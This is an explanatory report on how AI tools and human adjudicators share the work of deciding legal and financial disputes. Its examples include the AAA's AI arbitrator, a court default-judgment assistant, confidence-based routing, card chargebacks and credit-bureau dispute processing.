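# Dividing legal and financial disputes between AI and human decision-makers, and how AI autonomy should depend on the stakes

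## How is a dispute decided, and what can AI do in it?

Dispute resolution means settling disagreements over rights, duties and money. An adjudicator is the person or system that decides a dispute. Courts resolve some disputes, and arbitrators, ombudsmen, government agencies, and the complaints departments of banks and online marketplaces resolve much of the rest. Many of these bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort cases, summarise files, suggest outcomes and write decisions, and in a few places software decides on its own.

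An invented case shows the steps in deciding a dispute. A customer hires a builder to refit a bathroom for $15,000 and pays $9,000 during the work. The shower leaks through the ceiling below, and the customer withholds the last $6,000. The customer blames the builder's sealing, and another tradesman quotes $2,500 to redo it. The builder blames a pipe that somebody else fitted and wants his $6,000.

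### What goes in and what comes out

People use the word AI for quite different kinds of software in disputes. Fixed-rule software takes entries in set fields and applies the rules its programmers wrote. It can check from the date of the builder's invoice that he is still within the time limit, and calculate that a year's interest at 8% on $6,000 is $480. Strictly speaking, this is not AI, but *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that a decision can be fully automatic even with software this simple. The paper is from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices data protection in the EU's own institutions.

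A statistical risk score compares a list of facts about a case with the record of past cases and returns a number, such as a 70% chance that a customer sued over a building invoice will never answer the claim. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) call this predictive AI in *JudgeGPT* and write that its weakness is cases unlike any in the record.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text. It takes documents and instructions and produces text, such as a summary, a list of contradictions or a draft judgment. It can read forty text messages about grout, which the other two cannot. Because it samples its words from probabilities, the same request can produce different answers on different occasions, as Ferrari and colleagues explain. It also sometimes "hallucinates", producing plausible law that does not exist.

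### From filing to appeal

The builder first has to decide whether to sue. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) models this as a choice among three options for a claim worth v. Hiring a lawyer who charges p and wins with probability πL leaves the builder with πL·v − p on average. Suing without a lawyer has a lower probability of winning, πS, and takes drafting effort d. AI saves a share a of that effort, so this option is worth πS·v − (1 − a)d. Dropping the claim is worth nothing.

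In a made-up example, the builder has a $6,000 claim. A lawyer costs $5,000 and wins 80% of the time. He wins 50% of the time alone, and he values the evenings he would spend on paperwork at $3,200. He drops the claim because he would lose $200 on average whether he hired the lawyer (0.8 × 6,000 − 5,000) or went alone (0.5 × 6,000 − 3,200). If AI halves the paperwork, going alone is worth $1,400 on average, so he sues. With the same numbers, every claim between $3,200 and about $11,300 now goes to court without a lawyer. Before AI, claims under $6,250 were dropped and larger ones went to a lawyer.

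AI may be leading more people to sue without a lawyer in US federal courts. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million civil filings and found that the share of plaintiffs suing without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.94% after it. Average quarterly filings by represented plaintiffs fell by only 3.2%. The timing does not prove that AI caused the rise, though Zhang and colleagues, using prisoners' petitions as a comparison group, also find a relative increase of roughly six percentage points. AI did not clearly help plaintiffs win, either. Among freely drafted complaints in civil-rights and other statutory cases, courts dismissed 61.1% of those with textual marks of AI drafting, against 53.6% of the others. AI may write worse complaints, or it may let people file weak claims that they would once have dropped.

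AI can help with much of the work of recovering a debt like the builder's. A freelance HR consultant sued a hospitality business over about £7,000 in unpaid fees with the help of Garfield AI, an English law firm whose service is an AI litigation assistant. The firm's system produced the early letters, four witness statements and the bundle of documents for the trial in May 2026, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI lawyer achieves historic court win*. NDTV put her bill at £400 and reported that a human barrister appeared at the trial. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that a human judge awarded her the full sum after a three-hour hearing.

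Once a claim arrives, somebody has to check whether it is complete, in time, in the right court and on the right track. Ferrari and colleagues class flagging duplicate or out-of-time claims as a low-risk use of AI, and grouping similar cases as a moderate-risk one. Russia's Supreme Court adopted a plan in September 2026 under which AI would check attachments and the choice of court and help calculate fees, with pilots in early 2027, according to Klerk.ru's *ИИ будет помогать судьям готовить решения. Теперь официально*. These jobs are mostly clerical, but if software wrongly marks the builder's claim as out of time and nobody checks, he loses.

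Many small claims then go to mediation, in which a neutral person helps the two sides settle but does not decide the dispute. In England and Wales, 26.6% of mediated small claims settled in July 2026, according to the courts and tribunals service (HMCTS, 2026). An LLM can prepare people for the meeting. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that talks a party through the conflict beforehand and generates a report so that a person can oversee it. Its two studies compared the system with a human mediator on a quarrel between roommates, so the findings may not apply to a dispute over a building contract.

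If the case does not settle, the parties submit evidence such as the contract, photographs, messages and the second tradesman's quote. An LLM can summarise this evidence, arrange it by date, and point out that the customer called the bathroom "perfect" two days before the leak. It is harder to establish facts that the file may not settle, such as whether the seal or the pipe failed. A judge may need to hear both people and ask a question that neither expected, whereas an LLM will usually give an answer from the file if asked. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant for human judges that assesses which party is stronger overall, whether to accept each demand, and whether each argument is strong or weak. The answers on each demand matter most to the builder, because a finding that the builder is stronger overall does not establish how much the customer owes.

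The next step is to find the legal rule and its precedents, which AI can do. In much of the common-law world, a builder who has substantially finished a job can recover the price less the cost of fixing the defects. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use*, Judge Sarah Smith of Madison County, Illinois, uses AI for research, for organising complex cases and for testing her rulings against case law, but she establishes the facts and decides how the law applies to them herself. This division is less clear than it sounds, because whether this bathroom counts as "substantially finished" depends partly on what the law means by the phrase and partly on the condition of the shower.

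Her caution has some support. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2026 test in which the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of a set of complex legal tasks. The tasks were work that lawyers do, rather than deciding cases. Zhang and colleagues work for a company that publishes legal benchmarks, though it did not publish this test.

Once the judge has found the facts, the remedy is arithmetic. If the sealing was bad, $6,000 less $2,500 leaves $3,500, plus any interest and costs, which fixed-rule software can calculate. The judge then has to give reasons. LLMs draft these easily, and the Russian plan that Klerk.ru describes includes draft rulings, which the judge must check. For private forums, *When Large Language Models Meet Law* (2025), a survey, lists drafting settlement agreements for mediators and awards for arbitrators. Asking AI to help write up a decision the judge has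 already reached is different from reading a finished AI draft and asking whether it seems right. The parties may not be able to tell which happened, or whether the judge used AI at all. Mihalovich and Johnson (2026), in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial*, report that California judges are testing an AI assistant and that litigants will not know whether it is reviewing their case.

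Finally, the loser may appeal. Some courts rehear a small claim from the start, while others look only for a legal error or a serious irregularity. AI can compare the judgment with the case file and list possible grounds for appeal. In the narrower kind of appeal, the loser has to challenge the judgment's reasons, so a convincing but inaccurate explanation misleads the loser about why they lost and makes the decision harder to appeal.

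### Who agreed, who pays, and who can appeal

The builder's quarrel need not go to court. A clause in the contract might send it to arbitration, and the American Arbitration Association already offers an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes. If the customer paid by card, the first decision might come from a bank's disputes team. Details differ from country to country, but the usual pattern is this:

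| Forum | Who consented | Who pays | What appeal exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | The claimant; the defendant has no choice | Taxpayers and the parties | To a higher court, sometimes only with permission |
| Arbitration | Both sides, by contract, often in small print before any quarrel | The parties; in consumer cases the business often pays most | Very little: courts set awards aside for bias, fraud or excess of power, seldom for a plain mistake |
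| Ombudsman | The customer; law or membership usually obliges the firm to take part | Usually the industry | Often none on the merits, though a customer who rejects the result can usually still sue |
| A company's internal process | The customer, by accepting the company's terms | The company | Whatever the company offers, then an outside forum |
| Government agency | Often nobody: the law gives the agency the decision | Taxpayers | Usually reconsideration by the agency, then a tribunal or court |

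Legal limits on AI also differ between these forums, partly because parties consent to some forums and not others. Two firms that may choose any arbitrator they like are in a different position from a defendant who chose neither the forum nor the decision-maker.

Appeals can correct many first decisions. The tribunal revised the original decision in the claimant's favour in 60% of the British benefit appeals that ended at a hearing between April and June 2026, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). People with hopeless cases are less likely to appeal, and new evidence can emerge at a hearing, so this figure is not the agency's error rate. It still means that a first decision, whether made by a person or an AI, does less lasting harm when people can and do challenge it.

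### Autonomy, stakes and review

Autonomy is how much of a decision takes effect without a person deciding it. A program that calculates the builder's filing fee has little autonomy, while one that orders the customer to pay $3,500 without a person reviewing the order has a lot.

Stakes are the harm a wrong decision would do to the parties and to others affected by the same error. In the bathroom dispute, that harm seems to be $6,000 at most. If the same software misread the same standard clause in ten thousand building contracts, each customer would still lose no more than $6,000, but the total could reach $60 million.

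Review is a person's check of an AI output before it takes effect. An override is a reviewer's departure from that output, whether right or wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong, hinders review. EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, even though they could see the images themselves. EDPS concludes that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. A signature on a judgment therefore does not by itself show how much autonomy the software had.

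### Wrong decisions and late ones

Software will decide some disputes wrongly, but having people decide them is expensive. A hearing about the bathroom needs a judge, a room and a morning from several people. Suppose it costs $2,000 more than a decision on the papers, and a wrong outcome counts as a $6,000 loss. The hearing is then worth the extra money only if it lowers the chance of a wrong outcome by more than 33 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from one hearing.

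Cases wait when deciding them costs more than the system can afford. HMCTS tribunals had 887,000 open cases at the end of June 2026, 16% more than a year earlier, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*. More than half of these are employment claims that workers brought in linked groups, so there are fewer separate disputes than open cases. Small claims like the builder's also wait. In England and Wales, they took an average of 47.4 weeks to reach a first full hearing in July 2026, HMCTS reports.

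Delay also makes decisions worse. Lewis Silkin's *Employment Tribunal Delays* (2026), a law firm's article for employers, describes memories fading and witnesses moving to other jobs. A year after the leak, the people involved may not remember which day the builder sealed the shower. But hurrying judges has drawbacks too. Ferrari and colleagues report that each Brazilian judge closes over 2,000 cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day, which leaves less than an hour for each in an eight-hour day.

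Most claims never get even that hour. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) reports that claimants lodged a record 571,250 claims in the county courts of England and Wales between April and June 2026, and that 94% of the 368,000 judgments in that period were default judgments. Only 12,000 claims went to trial that quarter (Law Gazette, 2026), or about two for every hundred new ones. Often the alternative to AI is a claim form that nobody answered, or a builder who never sued, so AI should be compared with those outcomes as well as with a careful judge at a full hearing. A cheap decision that is wrong slightly more often might still leave more people with the right result than a good one that few of them can get. That depends on how much more often it is wrong, how much harm each mistake does, and whether anyone can correct it.

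Anyone planning to use AI in disputes has to answer three questions. Which steps should software handle, and which should people handle? Do the people assigned to check the software catch its mistakes? And how should the limits on the software depend on the stakes, when a wrong decision may mean losing $200 in one dispute and a home in another?

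## How can the work be divided between AI and people?

People and AI can share the work of deciding a dispute in six main ways, which the table lists roughly in order of increasing AI autonomy. They differ mostly in when a person looks at the case and whether that person can already see the AI's answer.

| Pattern | What the person sees first | Who can stop a wrong decision | What it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
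| AI checks a human decision | The case file | The adjudicator, who can also ignore the AI | Some mistakes, but no time |
| AI recommends | The recommendation, usually next to the file | The adjudicator | Searching through documents |
| AI drafts for signature | The draft, or the AI summaries that lead to it | The person who signs | Searching, analysis and writing |
| Human and AI decide independently | The case file, without the AI's answer | Whoever settles the disagreements | The cost of a second human decider |
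| Routing | The file in some cases, nothing in the rest | A person, but only in the cases that people get | All the human work on the cases that AI keeps |
| AI decides and a party may object | Nothing until somebody objects | The party, by objecting, and then a judge | All the human work on cases without an objection |

The order is only rough. An AI that decides alongside a judge has a formal say in the outcome, unlike one that drafts decisions for her to sign. But she may do little more than read the drafts, whereas deciding alongside an AI requires her to work out her own answer from the file.

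### AI checks a human decision

Suppose the judge in the bathroom dispute writes a judgment ordering the customer to pay the builder $3,500. Before she issues it, an LLM compares it with the file and points out a receipt for $500 in cash that she missed. She looks at the receipt and either lowers the amount to $3,000 or decides that the money was for something else and leaves the judgment unchanged. Judge Smith of Illinois already does something similar when she tests her rulings against case law.

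The main advantage is that the judge reaches her own view before the AI can influence it. However, this saves her no time, and most of the warnings may be false if serious mistakes are rare. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues) audited 100 default judgments, which courts grant when the defendant never answers, and found four that the court should have refused outright. Suppose a tool looked for mistakes that serious in the same 100 cases, caught all four and wrongly flagged a tenth of the other 96. About ten of the judge's roughly 14 warnings would be baseless, and after a few weeks she might stop reading them.

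### AI recommends

The audit was part of a Stanford project to build the Default Assistant, a tool that recommends answers to court staff before they decide. The tool handles claims by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. Fewer than 9% of defendants in California debt-collection cases respond, so court staff usually have to find the flaws in a claim themselves. Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court alone receive as many as 30,000 of these requests for default judgment a year. They have a few minutes to check about a dozen legal requirements, in files that averaged about 55 pages in the Stanford sample. Besides the four judgments that the court should have refused, the audit found four for too much money and 37 with errors that the claimant should have had to correct before judgment.

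The Default Assistant first turns the scanned pages into text. For each requirement, such as whether the debt is recent enough to sue over, it retrieves the four or ten most relevant pages, and an LLM picks out quotes and tables from them. Ordinary software then looks for each quote in the original documents and discards any it cannot find, which removes invented evidence. The LLM writes a short explanation from the remaining quotes and marks the requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied". A staff member can open the source page for each quote before deciding.

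Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students review 12 cases each and gave the tool to a random group of the students. Those with the tool got 4.9 percentage points more of the requirements right on average. They also spent 12.6 seconds less on each requirement, or about a minute and a half less per case. On some requirements, they did slightly better than the tool alone. For example, students alone were right about the date of the last payment 78% of the time, the tool alone 86%, and students with the tool 88%. Swapping the defendants' names for ones that suggest a different race or gender made almost no difference to the tool's accuracy.

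The averages don't reflect a trade-off on the requirement that the claimant not ask for more in the request for judgment than in the original complaint. The students' accuracy was 90% with or without the tool, but those with the tool caught about 18 of 19 defects rather than 11, and rejected roughly 20 sound requests rather than 14. That is probably a good trade-off, because a claimant can usually file again after a wrong rejection, whereas a wrong judgment can cost the defendant part of her wages. On two other requirements, the students caught one or two fewer defects with the tool.

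This pattern is weakest when people see the recommendation before forming a view and have little time to form one. The students had ten minutes per case. Court staff may have as few as four, which gives them more reason to accept whatever the tool recommends. A four-hour study also cannot show whether people stop checking after several months, and Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court before the tool goes into permanent use. However, the court's existing checks already miss serious defects. In a separate sample of 100 requests, the court had refused none on the audited requirements, although six had defects serious enough to rule out judgment.

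### AI drafts for signature

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a US non-profit that administers arbitrations, goes further by having its AI arbitrator write the whole decision for a person to approve. The AI arbitrator opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes it as open only to low-value cases without complex issues, though the rules set no upper limit on the sum in dispute.

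The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) apply only if both sides opt in. The AI makes a "preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed and issues as the award. If one side declines and their contract requires AAA arbitration, the case goes through the ordinary process. Once both sides have opted in, neither can withdraw on its own, but they can agree to take the case off the platform, or the AAA can decide that the case is unsuitable for it. The two sides can also agree at the start that the award will be only advisory.

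The claimant then has ten business days to file its documents, the respondent has ten more to file its own, and the claimant gets another ten to reply. The AI and the human arbitrator may consider only these submissions, and there is no hearing.

Next, the AI summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties comment on the summaries. The builder can point out, for example, that his summary omits the pipe that somebody else fitted. In LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025), Bridget McCormack, the AAA's president, presents this step as a big improvement on traditional arbitration, where parties often feel that nobody understood their main argument. The step probably does catch omissions, but an accurate summary of the builder's argument does not guarantee that the AI will give it the right weight.

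The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. The arbitrator must disclose any conflict of interest, and either party can object. The arbitrator reads the AI's summaries with the parties' comments and confirms the structure for the legal analysis, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). According to the American Arbitration Association's page for users, *AI Arbitrator*, the AI summarises the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, then analyses them. The arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis, and so correct mistakes, before the AI drafts the award. The AI still makes the first attempt at identifying what the case is about.

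Finally, the AI drafts an award with brief reasons, and the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing. The parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft. After the award, they have ten business days to request corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. So if the AI makes a mistake about the law on substantially finished work, only the human arbitrator can correct it within the AAA's process.

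According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), the AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, part of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. LawNext reports that the AAA ran over 1,000 simulated cases based on real, finished disputes, with arbitrators, lawyers and law students playing the parts. Filing a claim costs $2,500, including the arbitrator's pay, and filing a counterclaim costs another $2,500. If the AAA took the bathroom dispute, the fee for the claim would be 42% of the builder's $6,000, although the award can require the customer to pay some or all of the fee.

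The American Arbitration Association (AAA) claims that its AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35–45% and time by 20–25% compared with traditional documents-only arbitration. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes these figures to "early testing". *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave almost the same numbers in October 2025, before the launch, so they are not evidence of how live cases have gone.

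A separate AAA projection looks more doubtful. Akin Gump reports that the AAA expects a typical case to take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a saving of at least 40%. But the respondent has ten business days to answer the claim, and each of the three rounds of documents can take another ten. These steps can therefore take eight weeks before anyone comments on a summary or drafts an award. AI cannot shorten this part much unless the parties file early.

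### How closely does the human arbitrator review the draft?

The arbitrator can open the whole file and click from the AI's reasoning to the source documents, according to LawNext. The AAA also trains its arbitrators to review AI analyses and holds them responsible for catching errors. But in March 2026 a lawyer writing on Mondaq pointed out that the AAA had published no firm guidance on how deeply arbitrators must review the submissions and the draft. The rules require diligence but don't define it. The award is normally due within five business days after the parties' comment period ends, and an arbitrator can meet that deadline whether they read every exhibit or only skim the draft.

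Under the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the human arbitrator's role was "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the AI's preliminary decision. The February 2026 version added "revising as needed" and clarified that drafting starts after the parties have commented on the summaries. Neither change specifies how much an arbitrator should read. The AAA's descriptions also conflict slightly. Its website says that only the human decides, while Diana Didia, its chief technology officer, told LawNext that "the AI is issuing an award, but the human is validating it".

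Arbitrators in the tests reviewed case materials 30 to 50% faster and reported remaining confident in the outcomes. Either good summaries or careless reading could explain this. The AAA could help people tell which it was by publishing how often arbitrators change the draft, or by giving them test cases with known errors and counting how many they catch. A later section covers the results of such tests elsewhere.

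Two other features could make weak review more harmful. The arbitrators' edits are used to improve the system, so an error they miss may also look like a success. And McCormack hopes cheaper arbitration will let the AAA go from handling half a million disputes a year to five million. Unless it finds many more arbitrators, each would have less time per case.

The AI arbitrator does not seem to have expanded much so far. In September 2025, the AAA promised to extend it to more industries, more types of dispute and higher-value claims in 2026. Didia named insurance disputes between healthcare providers and payers as the next area, and the annual report mentioned select commercial disputes. Writing in *Arbitration* in May 2026, Lerner (2026) still expected the expansion later that year. In September 2026, Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) still described the product as a tool for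 documents-only construction disputes.

The AAA launched a second product from the same technology, the Resolution Simulator, which it announced in March (American Arbitration Association, 2026). It gives one party to a commercial or construction dispute a simulated decision based on what that party submits. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the AAA AI Arbitrator* explains that no human arbitrator issues this decision and that it isn't binding. The builder could use it to decide whether suing is worth the fee. But a mistaken forecast might lead him to accept a poor settlement, and he may not have the customer's best evidence to submit.

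Nevada's employment department planned a similar process, and in 2024 it hired Google to build a system that would draft rulings on unemployment appeals from hearing transcripts, with a human referee checking each one. It is unclear whether the system now drafts rulings in live appeals. Unlike the AAA's process, Nevada's includes a hearing. A referee who questioned the worker and the employer in person may notice when a draft misreports them, whereas an AAA arbitrator has only the documents. A reviewer who did not attend the hearing would not have that advantage.

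### Human and AI decide independently

A judge and an AI can also each decide the same case from the file without seeing the other's answer, so the judge cannot simply defer to the AI. The decision stands if they agree. Otherwise, a second judge settles the case, preferably without knowing which answer came from the AI.

This is still mostly an idea in dispute resolution, probably because a judge must decide every case in full. It saves money only where the alternative is a panel of judges. The Stanford team used an all-human version to make its answer key, with three law students checking each case separately and the majority answer counting. Even with written guidelines, the students agreed only 85% of the time on the date of the last payment and whether the claim was filed in time. A judge and an AI would therefore disagree fairly often, sometimes over questions that careful people also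 find difficult.

The results for that requirement give a rough idea of how well independent decisions can catch mistakes. Students without the tool were wrong 22% of the time, and the tool alone was wrong 14% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 3% of cases (0.22 × 0.14). Because the answer is either yes or no, they would agree in those cases and nobody would review the mistake. They would disagree in about 30% of cases, and the court would need a second reviewer for those.

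In practice, their mistakes would probably overlap, because a smudged date or a badly organised file can mislead both. If the students were also wrong in half of the cases the tool got wrong, they would agree on a wrong answer 7% of the time, more than twice as often as if their mistakes were independent. So agreement between a person and an AI is weaker evidence than it looks, unless somebody has measured how often they make the same mistakes.

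### Routing

A forum can give some cases to AI and the rest to people. The simplest way is to sort them by type. For example, the AAA offers its AI arbitrator only for two-party construction disputes decided on documents, and it moves cases that do not fit back to its ordinary process. Sorting by type fails when a case turns out to be harder than it looked, such as when a customer claims that the signature on the contract is not his.

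Routing by confidence tries to judge each case separately. The algorithm is short:

1. The AI decides the case and gives its answer a score, which should be the probability that the answer is right.
2. The software compares the score with a cut-off, such as 95%.
3. If the score reaches the cut-off, the AI's decision takes effect. Otherwise, the case goes to a person.

Suppose 1,000 building claims come in and 600 of them reach the cut-off, with an average score of 97%. If the scores are accurate, 18 of those 600 decisions will be wrong. If the AI is right only 85% of the time in these cases, 90 will be wrong. No person looks at any of the 600, so the forum may not notice the extra errors.

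An LLM's confidence scores can easily be wrong. Developers can ask the LLM to state how sure it is, or ask it the same question ten times and count how often it gives the same answer. Neither method measures whether the answer is true, so an LLM that misreads a guarantee clause the same way all ten times will get a perfect score for consistency.

A confidence score is calibrated if answers with a score of 97% are right 97% of the time. If the scores are too high but answers with higher scores are still right more often, the forum can test the system on cases with known outcomes and raise the cut-off. If high-scoring answers are wrong as often as low-scoring ones, no cut-off will help. A shared error, one fault that makes many decisions wrong in the same way, can be worse still. If fifty customers signed the same contract and the AI misreads it with 99% confidence each time, raising the cut-off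 to 98% lets all fifty mistakes through and sends people some decisions the AI got right.

A forum can check for this problem by sending a random sample of high-scoring cases to people who decide them without seeing the AI's answers. If it samples 100 of the 600 claims and the people decide them correctly, it should find about three AI errors if the scores are accurate and about fifteen if the AI's real accuracy is 85%, which is a large enough difference to notice. The forum would have to keep sampling, because new contracts and laws can make an AI less accurate without making it less confident.

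Routing easy cases to AI also reduces people's work by less than the share of cases it removes, because easy cases take less time. If an easy claim takes a person 20 minutes and a hard one takes an hour, deciding 600 easy claims and 400 hard ones takes 600 hours. Giving all the easy claims to AI saves 200 hours, a third of the work, even though they make up 60% of the claims. The right cut-off depends on how serious a mistake would be, which a later section covers.

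### AI decides and a party may object

Germany's automated payment orders can take effect without a judge, even though the software behind them is very simple. A creditor asks a court to order someone to pay a sum of money. The software checks the application's form and issues the order. Nobody examines whether the debt exists, and the order warns the debtor of this. The debtor has two weeks to object and does not have to give reasons. If the debtor objects and either side wants to continue, the case goes to an ordinary court, where a judge considers it on the merits. If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can apply for an enforcement order, which the debtor has another two weeks to challenge.

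This fixed-rule software works well for debts that nobody disputes, because a judge would add only delay and cost.

People who do not owe the money may also fail to object, because they are ill, do not understand the letter or never open it. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 orders are for debts that do not exist. If 60% of the recipients of those 50 orders object, 20 wrong orders stand. If they respond only as often as defendants in Californian debt-collection cases, about 45 stand. A forum that relies on a right to object therefore has to measure how many of the people it wrongly orders to pay actually object.

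Letting an LLM rule on the merits, with the same right to object, would be riskier than it sounds. A German debtor can read in the order that nobody has examined the claim, whereas a debtor who gets three pages of fluent reasons may assume that a judge has already rejected her side, and give up. If she does object, the judge needs to decide the case from the file. If the judge starts from the AI's ruling and only looks for errors in it, the debtor still hasn't had a fresh decision from a person.

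## How are mass financial disputes decided?

Card networks, credit bureaus and health insurers handle millions of disputes. Most of their software applies fixed rules, and the people who check its decisions may have only seconds for each case. As with Germany's payment orders, a refusal usually stands unless the customer objects.

### Disputed card payments

Suppose a woman finds a $180 charge from an online shoe shop on her card statement and tells her bank that she didn't make the purchase. She answers a few questions in the bank's app, and software assigns the dispute a reason code, such as fraud or goods that never arrived. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects her bank to the shop's bank and writes the rules for each code. No person has reviewed the case at this point, and perhaps no one will. Banks often refund small sums without investigating because an analyst's time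 would cost more than the refund.

US law limits what she loses while she waits. If she paid by debit card, the bank has ten business days to investigate. If it needs longer, it normally has to provisionally credit her account, and it can reclaim the money if it decides against her. It then has up to 45 days in total, or 90 for most card purchases. If she paid by credit card, she can withhold the disputed amount. Software can run this stage alone because the stage depends only on dates and amounts.

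A shop may end a dispute before anybody works out who is right. Mastercard's Ethoca Alerts service warns a shop that a cardholder has complained, so that the shop can stop the delivery or refund her. Otherwise, her bank may file a chargeback, which reverses the payment, and a shop that loses a chargeback also pays fees. A refund can therefore cost the shop less, even when it thinks she is lying.

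If the shop contests the chargeback, it sends evidence through its own bank. For online fraud claims, software can apply Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 rule. The shop must find two earlier undisputed payments on the same card, between 120 and 365 days old. These must share at least two details with the disputed payment, including the device or the IP address. The other detail could be the delivery address, for example. If the details match, the shop is no longer liable. Mastercard has a similar programme, in which shops share purchase history, device details and location with the bank that issued the card.

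These rules work well against customers who deny their own purchases. But if the woman's teenage son ordered the shoes on the family tablet, every detail would match even though she never agreed to the purchase. Whether she should pay depends on what he had permission to do, which the device record cannot show.

When the evidence is less clear, an analyst at the customer's bank reads the shop's documents and decides whether to continue the dispute. The two banks can exchange one more round of arguments, and then the network rules based on the documents. Few disputes get that far, because the losing bank pays a fee of several hundred dollars. The customer isn't a party to this last stage. If her bank drops the dispute after reading the shop's reply, her remaining options are to complain about the bank or sue.

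AI is now being introduced at several of these points. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, and in April 2026 announced six new or improved tools for handling them (Visa, 2026). One uses generative AI to write the shop's response and predicts its chance of winning. Another uses predictive models to advise the bank's staff on each case, and a third summarises the shop's documents for them. An analyst could therefore read an AI summary of an AI-written argument alongside an AI prediction. Visa gave no figures for how often any of these tools is right.

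The tools may also increase the number of contested disputes, just as cheaper paperwork led the builder to sue. A shop with a 20% chance of recovering $50 would not spend $15 in staff time on a response, but it would spend $1 on one written by AI. American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard accelerate AI tools for businesses* quotes ServiceNow, a software company that built a dispute system with Visa, as saying that AI can automate "the whole intake and resolution process". ServiceNow also made the more modest claim that its AI agents help human agents.

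### Disputed credit-report entries

The credit bureaus Equifax, Experian and TransUnion keep records of most American adults' debts. Lenders, landlords and employers use these records, so a wrong entry can keep someone from getting a home. ProPublica (2026) reported that Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant, lost about 85 points from her credit score because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. The loan's account manager confirmed that she did not owe the money, but all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers.

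The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, describes how such a dispute travels in the CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025) against Experian:

1. The consumer chooses a reason from a menu on the website, and software turns it into a three-digit code. If she writes or phones, an agent chooses the code.
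2. If she sends documents, an agent is supposed to decide whether they settle the matter. Experian resolves a minority of disputes this way.
3. Otherwise, Experian sends a one-page form through e-OSCAR, an online system that the bureaus share, to the lender or debt collector that supplied the entry. The form carries the code, the account details and sometimes a short description or her documents.
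4. The lender investigates and replies with a two-digit code, which tells Experian to keep, change or delete the entry.
5. Experian applies the reply and sends her the result.

The bureau has five business days to notify the lender and usually 30 days to finish. This process doesn't require an LLM, and its main weakness is that it loses so much information. For example, the CFPB alleges that Experian's website told people who had settled a debt for less than they owed to choose "Account paid in full". The software then sent the lender a general code for disputes about an account's status, although e-OSCAR has a code for settlements. The lender could look up the status and confirm its own record without checking whether it had agreed to a settlement.

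The CFPB also alleges that Experian accepted replies that made no sense. Some showed an overdue balance larger than the whole debt, and others dated the first missed payment a month after the consumer had paid everything off. In some of these cases, software allegedly changed the figures to make them look consistent, without asking the lender which was right. Human reviewers also allegedly failed to correct errors. In 2020, Experian's systems rejected some lenders' attempts to remove a person wrongly listed as a joint user. The disputes then went to human agents, who left the error in place in more than 1,700 files, according to the complaint.

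Experian calls the case "completely without merit" and says that it investigates every dispute thoroughly. The CFPB sued on January 7, 2025, and replaced the complaint described above with a second amended version that August. The court had dismissed some claims because they were filed too late, but in October it refused to dismiss the new version. According to the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the court struck out some of Experian's defences in January 2026, while both sides were still gathering evidence. None of these rulings decided whether the allegations are true.

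The evidence about Equifax is firmer because the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) contains a regulator's findings, though Equifax neither admitted nor denied them. Equifax handled about 765,000 disputes a month in a process the CFPB found "almost entirely automated". In the vast majority of disputes, it accepted the lender's answer without review. Its agents broke company policy by not looking at most of the documents people submitted online. Equifax agreed to pay $15 million and change its process.

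### What does the lender check?

Since the bureau usually accepts the lender's answer, the lender's investigator may be the only person who considers the dispute. In *Suluki v. Credit One Bank, NA*, Judge Chin (2025) describes one such investigation in detail. Khalilah Suluki told Credit One that her mother had opened a credit card in her name without permission. Her mother told the bank they had opened it together.

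Credit One's investigator, John Perry, read the form, its code and the attached documents. He confirmed that the Social Security number matched, checked two sets of fraud indicators, and found that someone had made regular payments on the card. A commercial database showed that Suluki's links to the account's address and phone number predated the account. The bank's policy required at least two "strong links" to hold a customer responsible, and Perry concluded that the account was hers. Six months later, a colleague followed the same procedure and reached the same conclusion.

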